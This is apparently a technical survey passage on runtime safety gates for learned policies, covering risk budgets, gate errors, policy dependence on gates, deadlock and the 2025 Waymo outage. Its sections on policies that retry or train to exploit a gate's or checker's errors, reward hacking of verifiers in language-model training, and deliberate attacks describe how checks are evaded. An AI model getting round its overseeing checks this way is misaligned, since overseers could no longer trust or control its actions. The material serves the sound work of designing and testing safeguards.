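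Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the same kind of budget in the robust shield described earlier. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this safe shield can also allow every safe policy. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the shield receives information that their gates don't. A poor declaration can make the shield block useful actions, but it can't raise the total risk above the limit.

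The 2025 version kept the probability of a violation within limits of 0.1 to 5 per cent, both during and after training, in six simulated environments with runs of up to 1,000 steps. In the two bridge-crossing environments, the shielded learner took much longer to find a good route than an unshielded one. *ProSh* (2025) applies a similar budget to expected cost instead of the probability of a violation, and its budget balances only approximately.

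Gates were attractive because they were separate from the policy, and declarations weaken that separation. The safety guarantee still covers every policy, but a language-model planner that outputs only actions would need an extra component to divide the risk.

### Where the gate's own errors enter the total

The gates described so far know the present state exactly. Wan and colleagues provide the accounting for a gate that has to estimate it, by splitting the gate's failure probability at each step into its sources. Their bound on the probability of a violation during a run of T steps is

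Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η

The state-estimation budget, Γ, limits the chance that the true state leaves the estimator's region at any time during the run. Each εₜ limits the chance that, at step t, the gate admits an action that isn't viable everywhere in that region, and the sum of these terms is the budget for the admission computation. The term η covers failures of the design-time certificate.

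Suppose the total risk limit is 0.001 over a million steps, and designers set aside 0.0003 of that total for errors in the admission computation. Each step then gets 3 in 10 billion. If the gate checks proposals by random simulation, and one simulation in a hundred would expose a dangerous action, the gate needs about 2,200 clean simulations before each decision to keep the chance of missing that action within the step's limit. It needs more simulations for actions whose danger shows up less often.

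A deterministic rule removes this budget. For the car, the gate can take the shortest distance and highest speed in the region, predict the next state and compare the remaining distance with v²/10. This calculation uses no random draw, so if engineers have proved the rule correct, it never admits an action that isn't viable throughout the region. Every εₜ is then zero, however long the run, which is why the earlier bound was Γ + η.

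Γ still has to cover the whole run. Suppose a distance sensor has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 m. An interval of about 6 m either side contains the true distance 95 per cent of the time at any one step. To contain it at every one of a million steps with probability 0.9995, the interval must extend about 19 m either side. That is only about three times as wide, but the calculation assumes that the normal curve holds for errors far rarer than engineers usually measure. If engineers can instead prove a hard limit on the sensor's error, the region always contains the true state and Γ is zero.

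Wan and colleagues also require Γ to hold for every policy. Measuring the estimator's errors only on runs of the current policy doesn't meet this requirement, because a new policy may take the car to places where the sensor works less well.

η must include the randomness of the world, and it must also hold for every policy. In the coin-toss example, η is 0.5 if designers count the left risky action as viable, and 1 if they count both risky actions as viable. The accounting therefore adds up the risks correctly, but designers still have to choose a branch in advance, as they do for a saturated gate.

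### Counting every branch offline

Offline verification of a known policy avoids that choice. Once the policy is fixed, the world model gives a probability for every possible run, and the verifier can add up the probabilities of the runs that end in a violation. For the left-only policy, the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which passes. The right-only policy also passes, and the policy that is risky on both branches fails with a total of 1. The verifier can approve both safe policies because it examines each one's behaviour on both branches. Goodall and Belardinelli note that for finite models the work grows only polynomially with the number of states, including any states added to track the specification.

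Heck and colleagues' results suggest how much this knowledge is worth. In eight of their 36 combinations, the policy met the limit without any gate, so an offline proof would have let it run unchanged. In those eight, the gate built from logs allowed between 84 and 99.7 per cent of the policy's choices. The timid policy in the small drone task had a risk of only 1.4 per cent, but under a 5 per cent limit the gate changed about one in seven of its choices.

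Developers must accept those changes to get a guarantee that still holds after they retrain the policy, although the gate may then interfere more often until engineers add the new policy's runs to the log.

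## Policies that search for actions the gate wrongly admits

A gate's measured error rate depends on which actions engineers tested it with, and an optimizer doesn't propose a typical sample. If it searches through enough actions, it may settle on the few non-viable ones that the gate wrongly admits. This can happen because the policy retries until an action passes, because training rewards it for getting past the gate, or because someone is attacking the system.

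### Retrying until something passes

A policy can keep retrying after the gate rejects an action without any intent to evade the gate. Suppose a delivery robot's planner lists routes from fastest to slowest, submits them one at a time and takes the first one the gate admits. The planner has no information about how the gate works. The gate tests each route separately with noisy measurements and wrongly admits 5 per cent of bad routes.

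If every route on the list is bad and the gate's errors are independent, the gate refuses all of the first k routes with probability 0.95ᵏ and admits at least one with probability 1 − 0.95ᵏ. Wan and colleagues give this second probability as 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. The robot is therefore very likely to end up on a bad route within 50 tries, even though the gate's error rate for each route is still 5 per cent.

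The result changes if the errors are related. If one faulty sensor reading makes the gate err on either all the routes or none, the probability that it wrongly admits at least one stays at 5 per cent however many routes the planner submits. If no two errors ever occur together, the probabilities add up, reaching 50 per cent after 10 tries and 100 per cent after 20. In this worst case, the probability for an error rate of α and k tries is the smaller of 1 and kα.

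Engineers who can cap the number of tries can use this worst case to set a stricter test. With at most 50 tries, an error rate of 0.1 per cent per route keeps the chance of at least one error at or below 5 per cent, however the errors depend on each other. If the planner can predict the gate's answers, the cap must also count the candidates it rejects internally.

Retrying is also risky when some of the routes are good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends a model from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) to calculate how often the chosen candidate is correct. If 10 per cent of the routes are good, and the gate admits all of these and 5 per cent of the bad ones, a planner with a single try takes a bad route 4.5 per cent of the time. If the planner retries until the gate admits a route, the chance that it takes a bad one rises to 0.045/(0.1 + 0.045), or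 31 per cent.

Checking each candidate several times helps only if the checks make different mistakes. Iyengar found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics questions, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. On a set of science questions, the same procedure cut that rate by a quarter.

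### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' Theorem 1(a) identifies what a gate must get right if its guarantee is to hold for every policy. It concerns the set of acceptable actions that the gate draws up at each step. For any given past, it states:

*The highest probability, over all policies, that a bad proposal takes effect equals the probability that the gate's set contains a bad action.*

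A proposal takes effect only if it is in the set, so a bad proposal can take effect only when the set contains a bad action. No policy can therefore exceed the stated probability. A policy that observes both the true state and the set can reach that probability by proposing a bad action whenever the set contains one. Otherwise, it proposes a fixed default, which is either viable or outside the set. If the default is outside the set, the fallback takes over.

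A limit on the probability of admitting a bad proposal therefore holds for every policy exactly when it also limits the probability that any bad action would pass the gate. In the robot example, where each route has a separate test, the probability that at least one of 50 bad routes would pass is 0.92. The 5 per cent figure is correct for one particular bad route, but it does not limit the risk from a policy that searches for a bad route that passes.

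Suppose the car from the earlier examples is 50 m from the wall at 20 m/s. The gate can calculate that every braking rate from 2.35 to 5 m/s² leaves the car able to stop, and certify that whole range. A policy could try a million values in the range without finding an unsafe one. Wan and colleagues note that when the state is known and the model is correct, existing gates already define a set of safe actions, through a barrier filter's constraint or a shield's list.

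The answer also holds for the design described earlier, in which the gate admits only actions that are viable throughout a region of possible states. The gate checks every candidate action against the same region, so retrying can't raise the probability of a bad action above the probability that the region excludes the true state.

### Learned and statistical gates

Many gates rely on a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how dangerous each action is in each state. A critic normally gives the same estimate for the same state and action, so its errors repeat, unlike measurement noise. If it wrongly approves one action out of 1,000 in some state, it is right about 99.9 per cent of them, but the set of actions it approves in that state always includes an unsafe one. A policy that chose at random would rarely pick that action, but an optimizer may pick it every time if it has the highest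 predicted reward, as risky actions such as braking late often do.

The critic's training data can make such mistakes more likely. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic that learns mostly from the actions of a cautious safety policy. When a robot has to handle a bag, that policy might never grasp it, so the critic has little basis for judging the grasping and dragging that the task policy will propose. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), the task policy headed for states that the safety policy had rarely visited in training. In one failed run with a cart and pole, the gate handed control to the safety policy before the mistake, but the safety policy couldn't prevent it.

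To reduce this mismatch, *FAITH* (2026) trains the critic alongside the task policy and keeps old data from unsafe and nearly unsafe situations. This improves the critic's coverage but doesn't prove that every action it admits is safe.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared two gates that used the same kind of learned fallback on a simulated car. One admitted actions based on a neural network's estimate of their safety. The other simulated the fallback's recovery before admitting an action. Across two tasks with five random seeds each, the simulating gate allowed no violations during training. The neural gate allowed some, but fewer than either of two methods without a gate. A learned gate can therefore be useful even when a policy trains against it, but it doesn't provide the theorem's guarantee.

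A gate's error rate can also change when developers replace the policy. Iyengar measured how often incorrect programs written by 17 language models passed a fixed set of tests. The rate ranged from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 per cent for the much stronger GPT-4o, and was strongly correlated with ability. Adjusting the pass mark for each model removed a similar effect in checkers that give a score, but a pass-or-fail test has no pass mark to adjust. Iyengar concludes that developers need to measure the checker again whenever the model changes. Developers who rely on a pass-or-fail gate therefore can't retrain the policy without reopening the safety case.

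### Training that rewards getting past a check

The clearest evidence on training comes from language models that are rewarded for each answer an automatic checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such checkers in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes errors.

Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions still scored 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 per cent without the errors. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In another study, a checker that accepted wrong answers with one particular feature reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent. A similar error that occurred only half the time when the feature was present did not cause such a drop, because it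 gave the model too little advantage.

A model can learn to exploit a checker's errors without access to the checker's code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) assumes only that a search process receives repeated rewards. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so a wrong answer that passes once becomes more common.

Errors that apply to many questions are especially easy to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) held the rate of wrongly accepted answers constant and varied how many questions shared the same error. The more questions shared an error, the more the model exploited it. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so that learning on one question couldn't spread to others. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. An engineer who counts a gate's errors without checking which situations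 share them could easily choose the worse repair.

A more accurate checker can help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak checker, which agreed with a reference panel on 76–82 per cent of judgements, with a strong one that agreed on 92 per cent. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong checker was still improving at the end. But Gupta and Joshi warn that a checker's accuracy before training is weak evidence of how reliable it will be during training, because the model's answers change.

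The checker's own records may not reveal the problem. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), acceptance rose throughout training, while true correctness rose, fell, or rose and then fell, depending on the starting point. In another, the same training record was compatible with both improving and worsening correctness. Researchers need a separate measure of correctness to tell these cases apart. In the experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact checker scored every answer while the model trained on a deliberately lenient checker. In every repetition, the model earned less true reward than it did when trained on exact rewards.

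A gate can have the same effect if admitted actions earn more reward than refused ones. Crashes during training would discourage a policy from exploiting the gate's mistakes, but only if the training environment registers the crash. If the simulator and the gate assume the same wrong braking strength, the policy can learn to brake too late without ever crashing in training.

### Deliberate attack

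An attacker can search for errors too rare for ordinary training to find, and can steer the system into the states where they occur. A low average error rate is therefore little defence, which is why Wan and colleagues' limits have to hold for every history.

Keeping the gate's code secret is weak protection, since a policy can find the gate's errors by using only its decisions. Developers can search for these errors before the policy finds them, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a method that compares a faulty checker with a stricter one. A search that finds nothing shows only that the generated cases contained no errors.

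An attacker can defeat a sound gate only by making one of the argument's premises false, for instance by interfering with a sensor or bypassing the gate.

### Policies that come to depend on the gate

Gated training can also produce a policy that behaves worse without the gate, as Phan and colleagues found with the pendulum controllers that could balance only with it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied this more widely in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, training 880 policies across 88 set-ups, with ten random seeds each. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. They varied the type of gate, the learning algorithm, and whether the policy received a penalty when the gate intervened. They tested each policy 100 times with the gate and 100 times without it, and counted a policy as dependent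 on the gate if its performance dropped significantly without it.

The table shows average success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with a gate that simulates recoveries.

| Task | Training | Success with gate | Success without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | gate only | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | gate and penalty | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | gate only | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | gate and penalty | 73% | 46% |
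| 3D docking | gate only | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | gate and penalty | 89% | 92% |

Dependence on the gate was partly due to chance, since policies trained with the same set-up differed with the random seed. Penalties made it less likely but didn't rule it out. It was more common with PPO, which learns from the actions of its current policy, than with SAC, which can reuse older experience. Policies depended least on gates that used a stored safe set and switched to the fallback only at the last moment. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that late intervention lets the policy explore more on its own.

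A policy can depend on the gate even if it succeeds about as often without it. In the 2D docking task with a stored safe set, PPO policies trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of runs with the gate and 83 per cent without it. But the gate intervened on 242 of the 349 steps in an average run, and without it the policies broke a speed limit on 155 of 230 steps. Policies trained with a penalty needed about one intervention per run, and broke a limit about once per run without the gate.

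Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found a stronger effect in a simulated navigation task with 1,000 random test layouts. A policy trained behind a barrier filter succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time with the filter but only 38.7 per cent without it. A policy that had never trained with a filter succeeded 51.4 per cent of the time. Adding a penalty for interventions during training raised the filter-trained policy's success rate to 99.0 per cent with the filter and 92.7 per cent without it. Most of that improvement came from the penalty, since a policy trained with the penalty alone reached 91.9 per cent.

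Yang and colleagues want policies that can run without a filter, partly because noisy state estimates make a filter hard to use on a real humanoid robot. Their trained robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs on its own. But a failure rate of 7.3 per cent in the navigation task is too high for anyone who needs a guarantee.

Oh and colleagues instead recommend keeping the same gate in training and deployment. They prove that a perfect gate keeps the system safe whatever policies training produces along the way. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also calls using the same gate in both phases critical, because the policy learns to cooperate with it and avoid unnecessary interventions. On this view, the policy's dependence on the gate is harmless as long as the gate is sound and always present.

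Dependence on the gate matters more when the gate makes mistakes. Hamilton and colleagues' policies averaged 242 interventions per run without a penalty and about one with it. If a gate randomly missed 5 per cent of the proposals that prompted these interventions, it would let through about 12 per run from the first group and about one every 18 runs from the second. Wan and colleagues' limit applies to both groups, but the first would come much closer to it.

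### Driving at the edge of the safe set

A policy trained for speed will often use all the room the gate allows. Suppose the gate runs often enough to let the car hold 20 m/s until it is exactly 40 m from the wall, and the gate then applies full braking. If the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of the expected 5, the car needs 40.8 m to stop and hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s. With the same brakes, a policy that brakes fully at 60 m would stop with 19 m to spare, and it could still stop if the brakes were almost a third weaker than expected.

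The gate's mistakes also cluster near this edge. If its estimate of the spare distance is never off by more than 1 m, it can wrongly admit only actions that fall short of the required distance by 1 m or less. Tests with a cautious policy will find few of these errors because it rarely gets that close to the edge, while a fast policy may reach it every time it brakes.

An active filter can make the system more sensitive to small model errors and disturbances. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) analyses a filter that limits how fast an aircraft pitches. Well inside the safe set, the filter does nothing. Near the edge, its corrections push two measures of stability towards zero. The gain margin measures how much more strongly the aircraft could respond to its controls before it became unstable, and the phase margin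 measures how much extra delay it could tolerate.

Engineers can move the edge inwards. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a barrier filter with a reserve, c, and admits an action only if

h(predicted next state) − c ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state)

Here h is the barrier function from earlier, and γ controls how quickly the system may approach the edge. If the model's prediction of the next h is never more than c too high, the real system satisfies the condition without the reserve. For the car, a simpler version adds 2 m to the stopping distance. A fast policy then brakes at 42 m, which is enough even if the brakes slow the car at only 4.8 m/s².

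Optimization doesn't use up this reserve, because the gate enforces the new edge as it did the old one. But runs of a cautious policy can't show how large the reserve must be, because they produce little data from the edge, where a faster successor may spend much of its time.

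## Stalling and lost performance under a gate

A parked car always satisfies the braking gate, and a gate that refuses every action can be sound, so the safety proof for gates holds even when the machine does nothing useful. Better design can recover some of the lost performance, but there are limits to what any gate can enforce.

### Why a gate can't make a policy finish its task

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which requirements a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and stop it. Firewalls and the access controls in operating systems are monitors of this kind. They have no information about what the program would do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions from this:

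- The requirement must judge each run by itself. "No secret leaks" doesn't qualify, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different.
- Once a run has broken the requirement, no continuation can repair it. Otherwise the program might stop before the repair.
- Every bad run must break the requirement after a finite number of steps.

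Requirements that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so these monitors can't enforce anything else. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can block every action except delivery, but it can't make the seller deliver, because if the seller does nothing, there is no action to refuse.

A monitor that is stricter than necessary still enforces the original requirement. At the extreme, a monitor that forbids every run enforces every safety property.

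Gates are more flexible than these monitors because they can refuse one action and let the run continue. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a similar result for gates that must decide before an irreversible action takes effect. Ray requires the gate to be sound and "transparent", meaning that it never changes a run that meets the specification. By Theorem 1, a deterministic gate can be both if and only if the specification is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to tell whether the history so far has broken the specification. For example, a gate that enforces a daily spending cap must keep a running total. Ray assumes that the gate always gets correct answers to the factual questions its check depends on.

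One direction of the proof is simple. If the specification is a safety property and the gate can recognise good histories, it blocks exactly the actions that would turn a good history into a bad one.

For the other direction, suppose the specification is not a safety property. Then some endless run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still be continued into one that meets it. The gate must therefore admit every action in the violating run, so it isn't sound.

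Ray's Proposition 1 gives the example of the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate admits a payment, it can't reverse it when no confirmation follows, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that would have been confirmed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but a gate has to decide immediately. Similarly, a gate in a car can't delay a steering command for ten seconds to see how the drive turns out.

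Ray also shows that letting the gate substitute actions doesn't enlarge the set of specifications it can enforce. For example, a car's gate could ensure arrival with a fallback that drives to the destination. But the gate would have to take over at some point, and the policy might still have arrived by itself later.

### Deadlines and proofs of arrival

"The car arrives within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a run that breaks it does so at a definite moment. But a gate can't enforce it just by refusing actions, because time keeps passing while the car is stopped. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a shared resource. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it by stopping the program.

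To enforce a deadline, a gate needs a fallback that can meet it. The gate would let the policy drive until the last moment when the fallback could still arrive on time, then switch. The fallback would have to drive the rest of the route, through traffic if necessary. Full braking is easy to verify largely because it doesn't have to complete a task. If the fallback has to be as capable as the policy, premise 6 of the argument for gates, that the gate and fallback are easier to verify than the policy, is probably false.

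Offline verification can prove that a policy reaches its goal, either eventually or by a deadline. A common method is to find a quantity that can't fall below zero and that the policy reduces by at least a fixed amount at every step until it reaches the goal. Schneider doesn't count theorem provers as monitors because they analyse the program itself and can draw conclusions about all its possible runs.

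Suppose the car starts 70 m from the wall at 20 m/s and its goal is to stop between 5 and 15 m away. Its policy holds speed while more than 50 m remain and then brakes fully. The car reaches the 50 m mark after one second. It then slows by 5 m/s every second, so it stops four seconds later, 10 m from the wall. This proves that the policy reaches its goal, but like any offline proof it covers only this policy in this world model.

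### Caution that costs performance

Most gates refuse some safe actions, because their safe sets are smaller than the viability kernel and have to allow for an uncertain world model.

*FAITH* measured this loss of performance on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to walk at a commanded velocity without any part of its body entering protected areas, which stood for people. One set of gates used barrier functions based on a crude model in which the robot can change its velocity instantly. Their gain controls how quickly the robot may approach a protected area, and a lower gain is more cautious. The table also includes the paper's own learned filter. Each result comes from 4,096 runs.

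| Gate | Runs without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 |
| *FAITH* learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The most cautious barrier filter reduced the reward by 14 per cent. The learned filter reduced it by less than 3 per cent and had the same safety rate, which corresponds to two violations in 4,096 runs. The comparison slightly favours the learned filter, because its policy had trained with it, while the barrier filters corrected a policy that had trained without a gate. The learned filter also has no formal guarantee.

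In a second task, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. The learned filter kept it out of the protected areas in 85 per cent of runs, compared with 22 per cent without a filter, but the reward fell by about a third. When the robot could not both stay upright and avoid the protected area, it fell away from it, because the specification didn't count falling as a violation. Most people would probably want the gate to protect the imaginary bystander in this way, but the fall is still bad for the robot's owner.

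### Switching back and forth

A policy that ignores the gate can keep proposing a forbidden action, which the gate blocks each time. Control engineers call the resulting jerky motion chattering. For example, the car whose policy always proposes full throttle brakes, accelerates and brakes again before stopping 5 m from the wall. A policy that took the gate into account could have slowed down steadily.

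Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024) reduced chattering on a simulated drone by having the filter minimise its corrections over two steps instead of one, which needed little extra computation. Changing how they trained the policy had larger effects.

### Deadlock

A barrier filter can also stall a robot permanently. Suppose a policy always drives a robot straight towards its goal at 1 m/s, and a wide, flat wall stands in the way. The filter limits the robot's approach speed to h m/s, where h is its distance from the wall in metres. At 2 m the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 0.5 m it cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s, and at 0.1 m to 0.1 m/s. The robot keeps slowing as it nears the wall and never gets round it.

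To go round the wall, the robot would have to move sideways. But the filter makes the smallest change that keeps the robot safe, and slowing down is a smaller change than slowing down and turning. Starting the robot off to one side doesn't help, because the policy steers it along the wall to the point nearest the goal, where it gets stuck. A round pillar is less of a problem because, if the robot is even slightly off centre, the part of its command that points along the pillar's surface carries it round.

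Robots can block one another even if each has a sound gate. If two robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, each gate stops its robot from moving forward. One robot has to back up, but neither gate requires this because both robots are safe where they are, so they can stay there and never arrive. The twelve robots that Mehmood and colleagues sent across a circle all reached the other side, but the safety theorem didn't guarantee that they would.

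### Safe commands that make the mission impossible

A gate can also allow a series of individually harmless actions that together make the task impossible. A delivery vehicle might drive safely past its last chance to turn towards a required stop, or use so much fuel that it can't reach its destination.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a gate built to prevent this. A mission consists of checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and a limited fuel budget. Before admitting a command, the gate simulates its effects several steps ahead and refuses it if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission. The fallback then slows the vehicle and follows the lane.

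The tests used a highway simulator and introduced faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a restricted area. Each method had 108 runs.

| Gate | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallback uses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex gate for vehicle safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Vehicle safety, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
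| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Vehicle safety and mission, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The gates that checked only vehicle safety detected none of the mission faults, because the faulty commands broke none of their rules. Checking the mission rules in the current state detected many faults, but usually too late to save the mission. Results were similar in a smaller test with a learned driving policy, where the new gate raised the success rate from 28 to 75 per cent over 36 runs.

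When the gate looked one step ahead instead of four, the success rate fell from 72 to 52 per cent and the gate used the fallback about three times as often. In runs without faults, the gate refused between 1 and 11 per cent of good commands, depending on how far it looked ahead.

The gate could block a bad command but had no good one to replace it with. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri examined, the fallback took over but couldn't rescue the mission. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures. In 24 of the 30 runs, the vehicle also broke a safety limit, so this gate wasn't sound in the ordinary sense either. They recommend adding stronger recovery and replanning, which would make the fallback more like a second policy and harder to verify.

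### Stalled robotaxis in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

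Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the cars idled while they waited. The following March, Waymo told city officials that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

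These checks worked like a gate that relied on people for decisions, with waiting as the fallback. In such a system, a small increase in demand can cause long delays. Suppose 70 operators each handle one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 100 the queue grows by 30 a minute. After half an hour, 900 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about 13 minutes to reach an operator. A power cut affects many cars at once, so testing a single car at a dark junction would not have revealed the problem.

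SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. That first figure may refer to stoppages rather than separate cars, since ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED reports that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo.

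Stopping was a reasonable way to avoid a crash at the junction, but a stationary car can still do harm. For example, it could break a rule against blocking an ambulance for more than a minute, which would be a safety property with a time limit. To satisfy such a rule, the fallback would have to move the car out of the way, which has its own risks, as the Cruise crash showed.

Some cars also blocked each other. According to an analysis by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, operators may need to free particular cars before others can move. This is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car separately.

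Waymo suspended its service that evening. It later made the gate more permissive by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Axios warned in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way of emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused its service there again in November 2026, after several cars couldn't cope with flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

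### Training behind a perfect gate

Oh and colleagues argue that a gate doesn't have to reduce performance. If a policy trains behind a gate that refuses only unsafe actions, it can eventually do as well as the best policy that is safe without a gate.

Their theorem concerns a perfect gate, φ. In state x, when the policy proposes action a, the system carries out φ(x, a). The gate meets two conditions in every state of the viability kernel:

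1. φ(x, a) always keeps the system in the viability kernel, whatever happens next.
2. If a already does so, the gate leaves it unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that every training run starts in the viability kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the gate, the rewards and the probabilities of the next states don't change over time. It requires some technical conditions too, such as measurability.

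Under these assumptions, the system stays safe throughout training. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this type also converges behind the gate, provided its usual conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold. If the trained policy's expected reward behind the gate is within ε of the best achievable behind the gate, the gated system's reward is within ε of the best that any safe policy could achieve.

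The last part follows from comparing two equations. Let V(x) be the highest expected total reward from state x. Let r be the reward for the next step and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E[V(x′)] is the expected value of V in the next state. For a policy behind the gate,

V(x) = maximum over all actions a of r(x, φ(x, a)) + γE[V(x′)]

For a policy that has to choose safe actions by itself,

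V(x) = maximum over safe actions a of r(x, a) + γE[V(x′)]

The gate turns every proposal into a safe action, and a policy can take any safe action by proposing it. Both maxima are therefore over the same set of actions, so the equations are the same. Because γ is less than 1, they have only one solution, so the highest achievable reward is the same in both cases.

For the car at 50 m and 20 m/s, the safe braking rates run from about 2.35 to 5 m/s². A gate that replaces any proposal outside that range with full braking is still perfect under this definition. The policy doesn't lose any performance, since it can learn to propose 2.35 m/s² itself. So the gate's replacement action can be crude, as long as the gate never replaces a safe proposal.

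The theorem applies to many of the problems described above. A policy that trains behind a perfect gate can learn to slow down smoothly instead of chattering, or to steer round the wall instead of creeping towards it, if the reward makes this worthwhile. The theorem is harder to apply when several robots learn at the same time, because each robot's environment changes as the others learn. It also compares the gated policy only with other safe policies. If the quickest route breaks the specification, every safe policy must take a slower one, whether or not it has a gate.

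### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a small two-wheeled robot car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a target without hitting a wall or any of four pillars. In the Circle task, it earned rewards for driving quickly around a circle inside a square of walls.

They compared the gated policies with two ungated methods. One was the same learning algorithm, SAC, with each run ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected penalty for violations within a set limit.

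In the Goal task, the gated policies earned about as much reward as ordinary SAC. CPO earned much less in the same number of training steps but caught up with more training. In the Circle task, the policy behind the gate that simulated recoveries learned fastest and earned significantly more than the others. The researchers suggest that the gate helped most in this task because driving fast around the circle often leads an ungated learner into the walls. In the Goal task, the car can often drive straight to the target, so the gate had fewer mistakes to prevent.

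These results show that a gate can improve training, but neither gate was perfect. The gate that simulated recoveries was sound for these tasks because the car is safe once it has stopped. It could still block a safe action if its learned fallback failed to find a recovery within 100 steps. The other gate, a neural network, allowed some violations.

### Policies trained without the gate

The theorem covers only policies trained with the gate in place. A policy may not suit the gate if developers add the gate after training or buy the policy from another company.

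Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured this with the simulated drone, which had to follow a figure of eight. The position limits were 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so an accurate policy would keep running into them. The highest possible score was 250. They ran each type of training with five random seeds and tested the resulting policies from 100 starting points.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Jerkiness with filter |
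|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| Penalty for breaking limits | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, penalty for corrections, safe starts | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |

Adding the filter reduced the first policy's score by about a tenth. Part of that loss came from the limits, because the unfiltered drone could fly outside them. Training with the filter recovered more than half the loss and reduced jerkiness by more than half. But a simple penalty for breaking the limits achieved most of the same improvement, and the difference between 210.3 and 214.1 is small compared with the variation between runs.

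The results were similar when the researchers flew a real drone along a different path, five times with each policy. Training with the filter raised the score from 263.5 to 316.1 out of 375, while the penalty alone raised it to 311.7. The filter's clearer advantage was safety during training. In simulation, the drone broke its limits in 0.22 per cent of training steps with the filter and in 82.8 per cent with neither filter nor penalty. Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, but the policy needed fewer steps to reach a good score.

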